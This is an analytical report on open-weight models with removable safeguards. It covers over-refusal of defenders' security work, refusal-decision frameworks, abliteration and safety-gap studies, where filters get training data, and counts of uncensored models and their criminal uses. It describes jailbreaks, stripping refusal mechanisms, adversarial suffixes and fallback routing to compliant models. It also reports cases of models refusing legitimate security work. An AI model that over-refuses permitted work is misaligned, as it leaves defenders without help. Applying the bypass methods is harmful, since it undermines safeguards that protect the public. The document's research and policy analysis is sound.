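Some defenders still hit refusals. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer's blog post from November, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for easy security improvements to the developer's own product. The agent found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The developer had run into the same problem before, when checking whether published attack code would work against the product.

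Refusals are a more serious obstacle during an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its July break-in. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and had to submit large volumes of real attack commands with them, which is the kind of material that anti-hacking filters are designed to detect. Using an open-weight model, the company finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

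These cases show that over-refusal is a current problem, but users could not have solved it by removing the safeguard, because the filter runs on Anthropic's servers.

### Refusing more accurately

A developer can also try to make refusals more accurate. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in security by rating each request on five properties. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, and they developed the method with security practitioners.

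The table shows ratings for a programmer's request that a model scan a private codebase for common security flaws. Two of the ratings come from Linder and colleagues, who rated the offensive contribution of this request and the frequency of a nearly identical one. The other three are estimates that follow their definitions.

| Property | What it measures | Scanning one's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Minimal |
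| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were malicious | Low for most software |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | One to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common |

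Honest programmers often ask a model to find security flaws in their code, and the answer could let them fix several kinds of flaw at once. A thief with stolen code could make the same request, but would learn only where the flaws were and would still have to write and carry out the attack. Since refusing would also inconvenience many people, a model should answer.

If the programmer also asks for working code to exploit any flaw, Linder and colleagues raise the model's contribution to "meaningful", because the model would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If the programmer then asks the model to find other people's vulnerable systems and attack them, the contribution reaches the highest level. A filter that blocked the whole topic of vulnerabilities would treat all three requests alike.

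Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so the same ratings can lead to different decisions. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues illustrate allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The scan meets both conditions for an ordinary application. A developer that rated the risk as medium, perhaps because the code controlled a payment system, would refuse the programmer's request under the same policy.

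The method deliberately ignores what users say about their purpose. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different opening words, and all three refused one request and carried out the other. An attacker can write any opening, so the researchers want the decision to depend on what the model would do. Under this approach, mentioning the blue team would neither help nor hurt a student's request.

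Campbell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that models should reason about intent and consider authorisation, because authorisation in real security work is explicit and open to audit. But Jones and colleagues note that a model can't reliably verify a claim of authorisation. The two goals become compatible if someone checks the user's identity outside the conversation. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their ratings with levels of access, so that a verified professional could make requests that the model would refuse from an unverified user.

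For now the method is a way of writing rules, and nobody has reported how a model trained on it would have handled the students' 2,390 requests. Experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, and the researchers call the frequency ratings "highly subjective". Because the method is applied to each request separately, it can also miss an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking parts.

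### Which remedy fits the problem

On this evidence, over-refusal in security is a good reason to make refusals more accurate and to verify professional users, but only a modest reason to value removable safeguards. The high refusal rates mostly come from closed models, whose safeguards users can't remove. The two open-weight models in these tests refused only 6.6 percent and 3 percent of requests, so removing their safeguards would get few more requests answered.

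On an open model, accurate refusals are also easier to justify than a wide safety margin that blocks borderline security requests. On a hosted model, that margin inconveniences defenders but also stops some attackers. Attackers can remove it from an open model, so there it mostly burdens people who use the model as published. A developer releasing weights could reasonably refuse fewer borderline requests than it would on its own servers. Defenders would then get most of the benefit of removing the safeguards without modifying the model.

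Security teams can already work around many refusals by keeping a second model that rarely refuses. Cisco Talos, a security research group, advises teams to measure their refusal rates and recommends several kinds of fallback, including software that automatically sends refused requests to a model the team controls. In an August 2026 article, the group notes that attackers mostly don't need to remove a model's safeguards, because they can also pick one that rarely refuses.

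The case for removal is strongest for specialists whose ordinary work looks like an attack. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, who says such specialists need to reproduce the flaws they find because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A supposed vulnerability may turn out to be unreachable in practice. Most of the students' requests were more routine than this, so the 6.6 percent figure may badly understate how often an open model would refuse such a specialist.

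Verification doesn't fully solve the problem for these users. Practitioners told InternetUA that even verified accounts can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next for the same request. Some also can't send their work to a provider. The technical director of Crowdfense, a company that deals in software vulnerabilities, said the company looks for flaws on local systems so that the material never leaves its control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before a fix exists.

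A company in that position needs open weights, and if its local model refuses, removing the refusals may be the quickest fix. How often that happens is an open question. Researchers could find out by giving the same professional tasks to a current open-weight model and to a copy without refusals, and counting how many more the altered copy completes. Neither Campbell and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues made that comparison.

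## What safety researchers and dataset builders have done with models that do not refuse

Removable safeguards might benefit safety researchers and dataset builders as well as security teams. Safety researchers study models without refusals to learn how safeguards fail, and people who build filters for harmful text use such models to write examples. Their papers usually name the models they used, so readers can check what each project depended on. Some projects needed only the weights, while others needed a model that would comply but could have got one in several ways. Few needed the freedom to remove a model's safeguards without asking its developer.

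### Learning how refusal works

The best-known result is from 2024, when Arditi and his coauthors showed that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity. They found a pattern that appears whenever a model refuses, but it could have been a by-product of refusing. When they suppressed the pattern, the refusals disappeared, which showed that it was the cause. This experiment required both the model's weights and the freedom to switch refusal off.

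Thinking Machines credits open weights with the finding that people can get round refusals by adding computer-optimised text to a prompt, and with the related finding that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Searching for the optimised text requires the weights, because it uses the model's internal calculations, but it does not change the weights. Researchers could therefore have done the search on a model whose refusals nobody could remove.

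More recent work examines how models produce harmful answers once refusal fails. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers know much less about this than about how models refuse, and traces different types of harm to one shared mechanism. Such research needs harmful answers to study, which a model that refuses does not give. But a jailbreak can also produce them, so researchers need to bypass refusal only during the experiment and don't need a permanently altered model.

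Some work by the Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also requires model weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Safeguards hardly interfered when AISI tested the hacking skills of two leading open models in 2026, and the same article suggests that AISI had little need to remove them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

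### Measuring what refusals hide

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, made removing safeguards a routine test with software that strips them from a model and compares the result with the original (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). The researchers call the difference in dangerous ability between the two versions the "safety gap".

Ideally, they would have asked each model realistic questions about weapons and cyberattacks and compared its replies with experts' answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could have been dangerous in itself. They therefore measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they had an AI model write 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and counted how many each model would answer. For knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves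 but test related expertise. They then multiplied the two:

Effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions answered correctly

The main results concern biology and Meta's Llama 3 models. The original models typically answered fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, though one with 70 billion parameters answered many more. Versions with the safeguards removed answered up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on the knowledge questions, which rose with model size from about 55 percent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 percent at 405 billion.

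The largest original model would therefore score about 0.04 if it answered 5 percent of requests. Stripped versions of the smallest and largest models would score 0.52 and 0.81 if both answered 95 percent. With refusals in place, most of the models looked about equally safe, but without them the larger ones were clearly more dangerous. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing an open model only with its refusals intact is misleading.

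Much of this result didn't depend on removing the models' safeguards. The software measures a model's knowledge from the probabilities the model assigns to the four possible answers, so it gets a usable answer even when the most likely reply is a refusal. The 95 percent figure mainly shows that the removal worked. By removing the safeguards, Dombrowski and colleagues learned that the models keep their knowledge afterward, which they could not have taken for granted.

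They also found that models they had retrained to stop refusing scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, according to an AI judge. Models whose weights they had edited directly, without retraining, answered about as well as before.

The product is only a rough guide to danger. It is too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless questions used in their place. The models also had only ordinary safety training, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a model designed to resist tampering.

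This project has a stronger case than most that it needed to remove safeguards without permission. Dombrowski and colleagues criticised Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek because nothing those companies had published showed that they tested their models with the safeguards removed. If removal had required permission, the researchers, like Tech Against Terrorism, would have had to ask the companies they were criticising. A year later, Thinking Machines invited FAR.AI to test its Inkling model for weapons and hacking risks before release. FAR.AI can therefore get access from some developers, but those unwilling to invite it may be the ones whose models most need outside testing.

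FAR.AI wants to encourage safeguards that are harder to remove. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a shorter account of the same work, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note that a standard set of attacks spurred image recognition researchers to build more robust systems. They hope their software will do the same for open models. If it does, outside testers will find it harder to remove the safeguards from new models, and FAR.AI will more often need developers to invite it to test them.

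### Putting refusals back

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia tried the reverse operation. They made a small, permanent change to the weights of four published uncensored models to strengthen refusal. Because the models had little refusal left, the researchers first gave them a standing instruction to reject harmful requests, which brought back the pattern of activity that goes with refusing. They then built that pattern into the weights and removed the instruction.

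The table shows how often each model rejected 550 harmful requests, and how often a well-known set of jailbreaks succeeded against it.

| Model the uncensored copy came from | Requests rejected before | Requests rejected after | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 23.5% | 46.0% | 90.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 50.0% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 44.0% |
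| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.8% | 100% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 64.4% | 92.0% | 80.7% | 64.3% |

The starting rates are surprisingly high for models trained to ignore safety. An automatic judge scored the answers on safety, so it probably counted harmless or useless answers as safe, along with refusals.

The repair barely reduced the models' general ability, and they still answered at least 99.4 percent of ordinary requests. Afterwards, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused every harmful request that was stated plainly, but the jailbreaks still worked 82 percent of the time. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend the method only as a supplement to other defences. When the researchers left out the standing instruction, three of the four models refused fewer harmful requests than before the repair.

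The experiment suggests that making a model uncensored hides its capacity to refuse without destroying it. The team needed uncensored models to learn this, and used ones that other people had already published. Restoring refusals to such models is of doubtful practical benefit, though, because someone who downloads an uncensored model on purpose is unlikely to want them back. A more plausible user is a company that accidentally weakened a model's refusals while training it on its own data.

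Abu Shairah and colleagues also strengthened refusal in nine ordinary models, which required access to the weights but not copies with refusal removed. The share of harmful requests that one model, Yi 6B, rejected rose from 81.3 to 99.5 percent. The change also reduced the smallest model's compliance with harmless requests from 98.6 to 91.4 percent.

### Where filters get their harmful examples

Providers filter prompts and answers with classifiers that label them as harmful or safe. Researchers also use these classifiers to score experiments, as the team in Saudi Arabia did. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it needs both harmful and safe answers. If every dangerous question in its training data came with a refusal, it would have no examples of harmful answers. It might then classify answers by topic, and block a warning about a poison as readily as instructions for making one.

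Topic and wording are poor guides to harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" when valuing assets. A general filter may not flag it, but in finance a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding one could mislead investors.

A model with well-trained refusals will write safe answers but decline to write unsafe ones. Dataset builders have found several ways round this, and only some of them involve uncensored models. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent prompts to eight models for *WildGuard*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. Each prompt came with an instruction either to comply or to refuse. Three of the models were published uncensored models, and the others were ordinary ones such as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then checked the answers and relabelled those that didn't match the instruction.

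*HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for programs that judge harmfulness, also contains answers from a published uncensored model. The team put plain questions to models without safety training to avoid more complicated ways of getting harmful text. They used these models for convenience, and other teams did without them.

Some researchers used an old model. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia chose Mistral 7B, released in 2023, because its safeguards are weak. It complied with so many harmful requests that the team had too few refusals and had a Google model write 5,200 of them. Choi and colleagues chose the chat version of Mistral 7B for the same reason when they built a filter for finance, medicine and law.

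Developers also often publish a base model, the version that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant and refuse requests. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used base models to write unsafe answers because its finished models rarely produce any. Base models are awkward to work with, however. For *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), a study of whether a model that passes safety tests will stay safe after an update, researchers wanted 1,000 unsafe examples. Their base model didn't reliably produce coherent or unsafe answers on request, so they had to show it samples they had written themselves.

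The table lists the sizes of four of these datasets and the results their builders report. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of harmful text that a classifier flags with the share of flagged text that is harmful.

| Builders | Labelled examples | Source of harmful answers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 92,000 | Eight models, three of them uncensored | Jailbreak success against a filtered model fell from 79.8% to 2.4% |
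| Ghosh and colleagues | 34,248 | An old model with weak safeguards | Average score of 81.6, against 82.8 for WildGuard |
| Choi and colleagues | 58,928 | An old model with weak safeguards | Up to 8.9% better than WildGuard on prompts and 15.3% on answers |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 1.19 million | Mainly base models | Average score of 90.0 on English prompts, against 87.0 for the best rival |

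The builders made these measurements themselves, and some favor their own models. Choi and colleagues got their largest gains on a test they had written. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a lenient mode, and its average of 90.0 uses the better mode's score on each test. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the best rival and about level with WildGuard.

None of the four teams compared a classifier trained on text from uncensored models with one trained on harmful text from elsewhere. But Ghosh and colleagues' classifier scored within about a point of WildGuard with just over a third as many training examples and no uncensored model, so uncensored models were evidently not essential.

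WildGuard was also useful to researchers because it detects refusals. In tests by Rao and colleagues, it scored 92.8, while a search for phrases typical of refusals scored 71.0. Campbell and colleagues later used this kind of phrase search to count refusals in the student competition.

Old models are less suitable for writing a filter's training examples when the filter has to recognise expert knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether Mistral's answers were coherent, which may do little harm in a filter for threats or abuse. But a filter meant to catch detailed help with chemical weapons should learn from answers that a capable model might give, and a small model from 2023 is unlikely to write them.

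*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used its own helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, to generate training data for filters covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, and the model turned them into example questions with harmful and harmless answers. It also generated new jailbreaks for the filters to learn from. The team still had to screen out occasional refusals.

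Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filters, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic reported that a later version blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent without the filters. It raised the refusal rate for real users by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

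An outside group that wanted to build a filter of this quality would need a capable model that complies with requests about weapons. Unless a developer lent it one, the group would have to remove the safeguards from an open model itself. This is probably the best argument for removability that dataset builders have, but a model that can write realistic weapons advice for a filter could write the same advice for an attacker.

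For building most other filters, open weights matter more than removable refusals. Ghosh and colleagues built their classifier by retraining Meta's Llama 3.1, and Thinking Machines notes that OpenAI made a set of safety classifiers from its own gpt-oss models. Neither project required removing a model's refusals.

Permanent refusals would still affect dataset builders indirectly. A developer who made refusals impossible to remove would have little reason to also publish the base model, which has no refusals. If developers stopped releasing base models for this reason, dataset builders would lose a source they now use without having to remove refusals. They would still have the older models, which nobody can withdraw.

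### Does removal change anything else?

Research on a model stripped of its refusals depends on the assumption that the model is otherwise the same as the original. Fafuła (2026), an independent researcher, tested this assumption in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* on a task unrelated to safety. Models played the research director of an investment fund. Each received the same analysts' notes and record of a debate, decided whether a share would rise or fall, gave its confidence level and wrote a short criticism of its own decision.

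Fafuła had four models make decisions about 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange over 18 weeks, repeating each decision five times. The models were Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and an uncensored copy of each, with both copies made by the same uploader. None of the models refused any of the 21,600 decisions. Because the originals never refused, any difference between a copy and its original was a side effect of removing the safeguards.

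| What changed in the uncensored copy | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that the price would rise | Up 12.2 percentage points | Up 7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | Down 0.008 | Up 0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | From 3.68 to 2.73 | From 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Share of forecasts for one week, the shortest option | Almost 100% in both | From about 95% to about 55% |

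The uncensored copies were more optimistic in weeks when the market fell as well as when it rose, so a rising market doesn't explain the difference. A general loss of ability doesn't explain it either, because the two Qwen3 models followed the instructions equally well but made considerably different decisions. None of the four models could predict prices, so the extra optimism didn't reflect insight.

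The rise in optimism is the most reliable of these findings because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. A second prediction, that the copies would report very low confidence less often, failed because hardly any model reported it. The count of doubtful words is weaker evidence because Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run.

Fafuła also stresses that removal raised confidence in one model family and lowered it in the other, Gemma. Gemma's average fell only slightly, by less than 0.01, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16 to 30 percent. When Fafuła repeated a decision, the less confident copy was still no more likely than the original to give a different answer.

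The study covers one task, in Polish, with copies from one uploader whose exact method is not public, so it can't show whether every way of removing refusals has these effects. Fafuła also suggests the optimism could be part of a broader shift towards positivity or agreeableness, rather than specific to finance.

Another comparison from 2026 fits that suggestion. It tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B against an uncensored copy downloaded about 216,000 times. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the copy scored 83.8 percent, close to the original's 84.4. On a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body, the copy scored 34.5 percent, down from the original's 40.3. A more agreeable model might well accept more popular errors, but neither comparison tested that explanation. Arditi and his coauthors had noticed a similar drop on the same test in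 2024.

How much these side effects matter depends on the research. They hardly affect a dataset of harmful answers, because people or other models check the labels and it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote the answers was optimistic. They probably have a modest effect on tests of dangerous knowledge, since removing refusals leaves knowledge almost intact. They are a serious problem for anyone studying how cautious, honest or confident a model is. A researcher who found that an uncensored copy made reckless decisions couldn't tell whether the original had the same tendency, hidden by its refusals, or whether removing the refusals had created it.

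Ready-made copies can also introduce errors into comparisons. In an early trial, Fafuła compared an original model with a copy after different software had compressed each to save memory, and the copy appeared to express less doubt. When the models were uncompressed, the Gemma copy instead expressed less confidence than the original. One of the new copies also included an outdated file that garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed only by checking the exact text that reached each model, and had to discard and re-collect that copy's results.

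A less careful researcher could have published either error as a discovery about refusal. The uploader of the Qwen3.5 copy describes it as a crude proof of concept, and its popularity doesn't show how suitable it is for research. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by stripping the model themselves, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, or by getting a documented helpful-only version from its developer. Careful researchers therefore have little use for the thousands of uncensored copies on hosting sites, even when they need the freedom to make one.

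## What people do with uncensored models

People outside research download uncensored models in large numbers, but it is hard to know why because, as WYSU notes, developers can't see what anyone asks the models. Researchers have instead studied public evidence, such as models on hosting sites, programs on code-sharing sites and advertisements on criminal forums.

Three large-scale studies have examined uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from a security research company, traces models from the people who remove their safeguards to the programs that use them. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted models and tested how readily a sample of them answered harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues, also looked for uncensored models in criminal services.

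### Why the counts differ

All three studies searched Hugging Face, yet their headline figures range from 3,471 to 11,598.

| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Headline count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, without compressed copies | 3,471 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages that matched a list of search terms, with compressed copies | 8,608 |
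| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without adequate safeguards, with compressed copies | 11,598 |

Most of the gap comes from how the two counts treat repackaged copies. Many models are too large for a home computer in their original form, so volunteers compress them by storing each number less precisely, then publish the result. 10a Labs found 8,164 of these copies, about 2.4 for each original, and reported them separately. Lin and colleagues included 8,647 copies in their total. Without the copies, their total falls to 2,951, below 10a Labs' count of originals.

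Lin and colleagues also used a broader definition. 10a Labs counted a model only if someone had set out to remove its safeguards, while Lin and colleagues included models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral published without safety training.

Sokhansanj's search terms included "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". "Roleplay" picks up models built to play fictional characters, whether or not anyone has modified their refusal behavior.

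Lin and colleagues tested their count more thoroughly than 10a Labs did. They trained a program to identify uncensored models from the models and datasets their makers had used. On models they had already labelled, the program was right 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for a simple keyword search. They then tested 84 models that it had classed as uncensored and concluded that all of them were. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and threw out 30 percent as irrelevant, but no person checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. However, the definition behind Lin and colleagues' count fits the question of removability less well.

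### Many makers, few distributors

Stripping safeguards from models and distributing the results are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model, and 61 percent of them had published only one. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the compressed copies. One of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, so uncensored models are a small part of its output. Another takes requests from the public.

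The number of uncensored models published each month rose sharply after software automated the removal of safeguards in late 2025. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before one popular tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The tool accounts for just over half of the newer models. The others still average roughly 150 a month, well above the earlier average, so either other methods were growing too or some uploaders used the tool without mentioning it. 10a Labs found no indication of which method was used for 21 percent of the originals.

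The number of new programs built on uncensored models also grew, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but this growth began to accelerate before the automated tool existed. 10a Labs attributes this to easier installation. Of the programs it found, 43 percent refer in their documentation to a registry that lets users install a model with one command. A single family of uncensored models, which the registry offers by default, powers 30 percent of the programs.

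Programmers seem to mostly use whichever model is easiest to install. The increase from 89 to 338 models a month may therefore have expanded what people can choose from much more than what they do. It could still matter when a new model is much more capable than the older models programmers favour, because they would then have a reason to switch.

Download figures give another rough measure of demand. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, from the earliest models to September 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that people often run at home, had 38.4 million on its own. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. But about 73 million of these were downloads of seven official releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, so the larger total is a poor measure of how popular uncensored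 models are.

Both totals are numbers of downloads, not people. If one person downloads a model to two machines, Hugging Face counts two downloads, and it can't count copies that people get elsewhere.

The two studies that looked at distribution also seem to disagree about whether compressed copies matter. 10a Labs regards them as the step that makes a model usable, while Sokhansanj reports that compressed models account for only 10.1 percent of downloads. That figure is almost certainly too low. The account with the most downloads in Sokhansanj's data, 21.5 percent of the total, is also the busiest producer of compressed copies in 10a Labs' data. Sokhansanj treated any model without an explicit label as uncompressed, which probably explains the discrepancy.

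### How uncensored the models are

Sokhansanj tested whether the models were in fact uncensored by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the ordinary models with 19.2 percent. GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj also graded 300 of them by hand, and for 299 of these, the hand grade matched GPT-5's on whether the model had complied.

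Only a few of the 20 modified models were versions of the five ordinary ones, so these figures mostly don't compare the same models before and after removal. The five ordinary models also differed a good deal from one another. One, a small model from DeepSeek, complied with 39 percent of the requests although nobody had tried to uncensor it.

Lin and colleagues came closer to a true comparison by testing 12 models made by each of four methods alongside the original models, using 55 harmful requests. Models whose weights had been edited directly answered 68.0 percent of the requests without refusing, compared with 12.5 percent for their originals. For retrained models, the share rose from 20.6 to 77.6 percent. Compression made little difference, as expected, since it isn't meant to change a model's behaviour.

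On these measures, models published as uncensored still refuse between a fifth and a third of harmful requests. The true share may be smaller, because Lin and colleagues searched the answers for 227 phrases typical of refusals, so an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the information could count as a refusal. Even so, a security team or a criminal who downloads an uncensored model at random can't be sure it will always comply.

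Some of the requests in Sokhansanj's test were also unsafe only under one country's law. The list covers methamphetamine and phishing, but it was designed partly around Chinese regulations, so it includes a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. In most democracies both are ordinary political speech. Someone who removes a Chinese model's safeguards to write such a post benefits from being able to do so, yet in this test the answer counts as compliance with an unsafe request. It is unclear how many people need to remove safeguards for this purpose, because the unmodified models, including Chinese ones, often answered these requests anyway.

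### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used an uncensored model, recommended one or selected one by default. General chatbots made up 37 percent of them. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each, and erotic role-play and storytelling made up about 6 percent.

An AI classifier labelled 411 of the programs, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. 10a Labs reports no category for plainly legitimate programs, and its figures don't show how many of the ambiguous ones served honest users.

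The 25 percent is uncertain too. A program counted as explicitly malicious if it was designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. A penetration tester's tool is also designed for hacking, and the last part of the definition could cover a program that writes erotic stories. 10a Labs didn't have people check the labels, so nobody knows how often the classifier made such mistakes. If it caught every malicious program but also mislabeled one in ten of the others as malicious, it would report 25 percent when the true share was about 17 percent.

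Human reviewers found far less to worry about. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals spend seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects. They found 229 that ran on uncensored models and judged most of them benign. They classed 14, or 6 percent, as malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling and none for hacking. One was a chatbot that imitated Hitler, which its maker had created by training a small research model on Hitler's speeches and letters.

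The two results are hard to reconcile completely. Lin and colleagues searched only for the names of models, while 10a Labs collected its data later and searched for particular kinds of application as well, so it may have found hacking tools that were missing from the earlier sample. 10a Labs found nine malware generators, including one by a programmer who also published a hacking assistant. But nine is a small part of 411, so much of the malicious category must be programs whose purpose is more debatable.

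The search method strongly affects what a study finds. When Lin and colleagues turned from GitHub to commercial websites, they confirmed 52 services that ran on uncensored models, and 37 of these offered erotic role-play. They found candidate services partly through two directories of erotic chatbots, so erotica was very likely to be the most common use in their sample.

Even with that caution, the purposes makers declare for their models are informative. Lin and colleagues read the descriptions and tags of the models they counted, many of which listed several purposes.

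| Declared purpose | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| Erotic or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |

Security work dominates the public debate, but fewer than one in 25 uncensored models are described as being for it. Far more are for private conversation and adult fiction. These uses are relevant mainly to the argument that adults should control their own tools, and they provide little evidence that either defenders or hackers depend on removing safeguards. However, a general-purpose model can be used for security work even if its description doesn't mention it.

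Lin and colleagues file every purpose in the table, including medical advice, under "malicious functionalities". They also put a company that makes its own models for offensive security in this category. The company offers on its website to explain how to attack a site by flooding it with traffic, but it presents the product as an assistant for teams that build and secure software. Both descriptions could be accurate. Counting the company as a criminal service, or as proof that defenders need uncensored models, would mean relying on a label.

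### The work that nobody has counted

None of the three studies measured how much legitimate work people have done with uncensored models. A program on GitHub shows only that somebody wrote it. Users can bookmark a project with a star, and the 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars in total. One group of 109 programs had 4,264 of them, and the other programs averaged fewer than five each. Many may have had no user except their author.

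A penetration tester who runs an uncensored model on a laptop leaves no public record, and a client's contract may forbid the tester to discuss the job. Fraudsters leave no record of their use either, but they sometimes advertise to one another on forums, and Lin and colleagues monitored three such forums. Nobody has made a similar effort to find honest users. A search of academic papers would have found the WildGuard project, which used three published uncensored models, but none of the studies included such a search.

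The studies also can't show what would have happened without the models. Sixteen percent of the programs 10a Labs studied process documents. Some of their developers may have chosen an uncensored model because an ordinary one refused to summarise a police report, while others may have picked the first model on the list. Only the first group would have gained from the removal of safeguards, and the programs on GitHub don't show which group a developer belongs to.

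A survey could answer this better than another count. Researchers could take a random sample of the programs and ask the developers why they chose an uncensored model, what they had tried first and who uses the result. Some would not reply and some would lie, but the answers would at least be about how the models are used.

### Criminal services

The evidence of criminal use is stronger, though most of it concerns services for sale rather than completed crimes. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Of these, 62.5 percent promoted applications for purposes such as writing malware, hacking and erotic role-play. In the rest, experienced users taught others how to build their own. One shared a script for a private hacking assistant and explained how to run it on any of several uncensored models, so readers wouldn't have to pay for a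 commercial one.

The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals and the best-known product in the listings, claimed that it ran on GPT-J-6B. EleutherAI released that model before refusal training was common, and Lin and colleagues list it among the earliest uncensored models on Hugging Face, where it appeared in March 2022. If so, WormGPT depended on open weights but not on safeguards being removable. Permanent refusals in later models would not have stopped it, though they might have kept it from improving.

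Removal mattered more directly for an erotic role-play service that Lin and colleagues examined, which had more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month. They learned from its users' discussions that it ran two published uncensored models under new names that hid their origin. An earlier news report on data stolen from the service had described user-written scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The service had begun deleting such scenarios, and some of their creators responded by rewording them.

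This is documented harmful use of uncensored models by a business with paying members. However, higher-paying members could also use mainstream models, including GPT-4, and the study does not show which model answered which scenario, so some of the answers may not have come from uncensored models.

Lin and colleagues also identified ten commercial websites that ran on uncensored models and offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the ten belongs to the company that markets its product to software teams, so fewer than ten websites in this sample sell such help to criminals. The researchers did not trace any of the websites to a victim.

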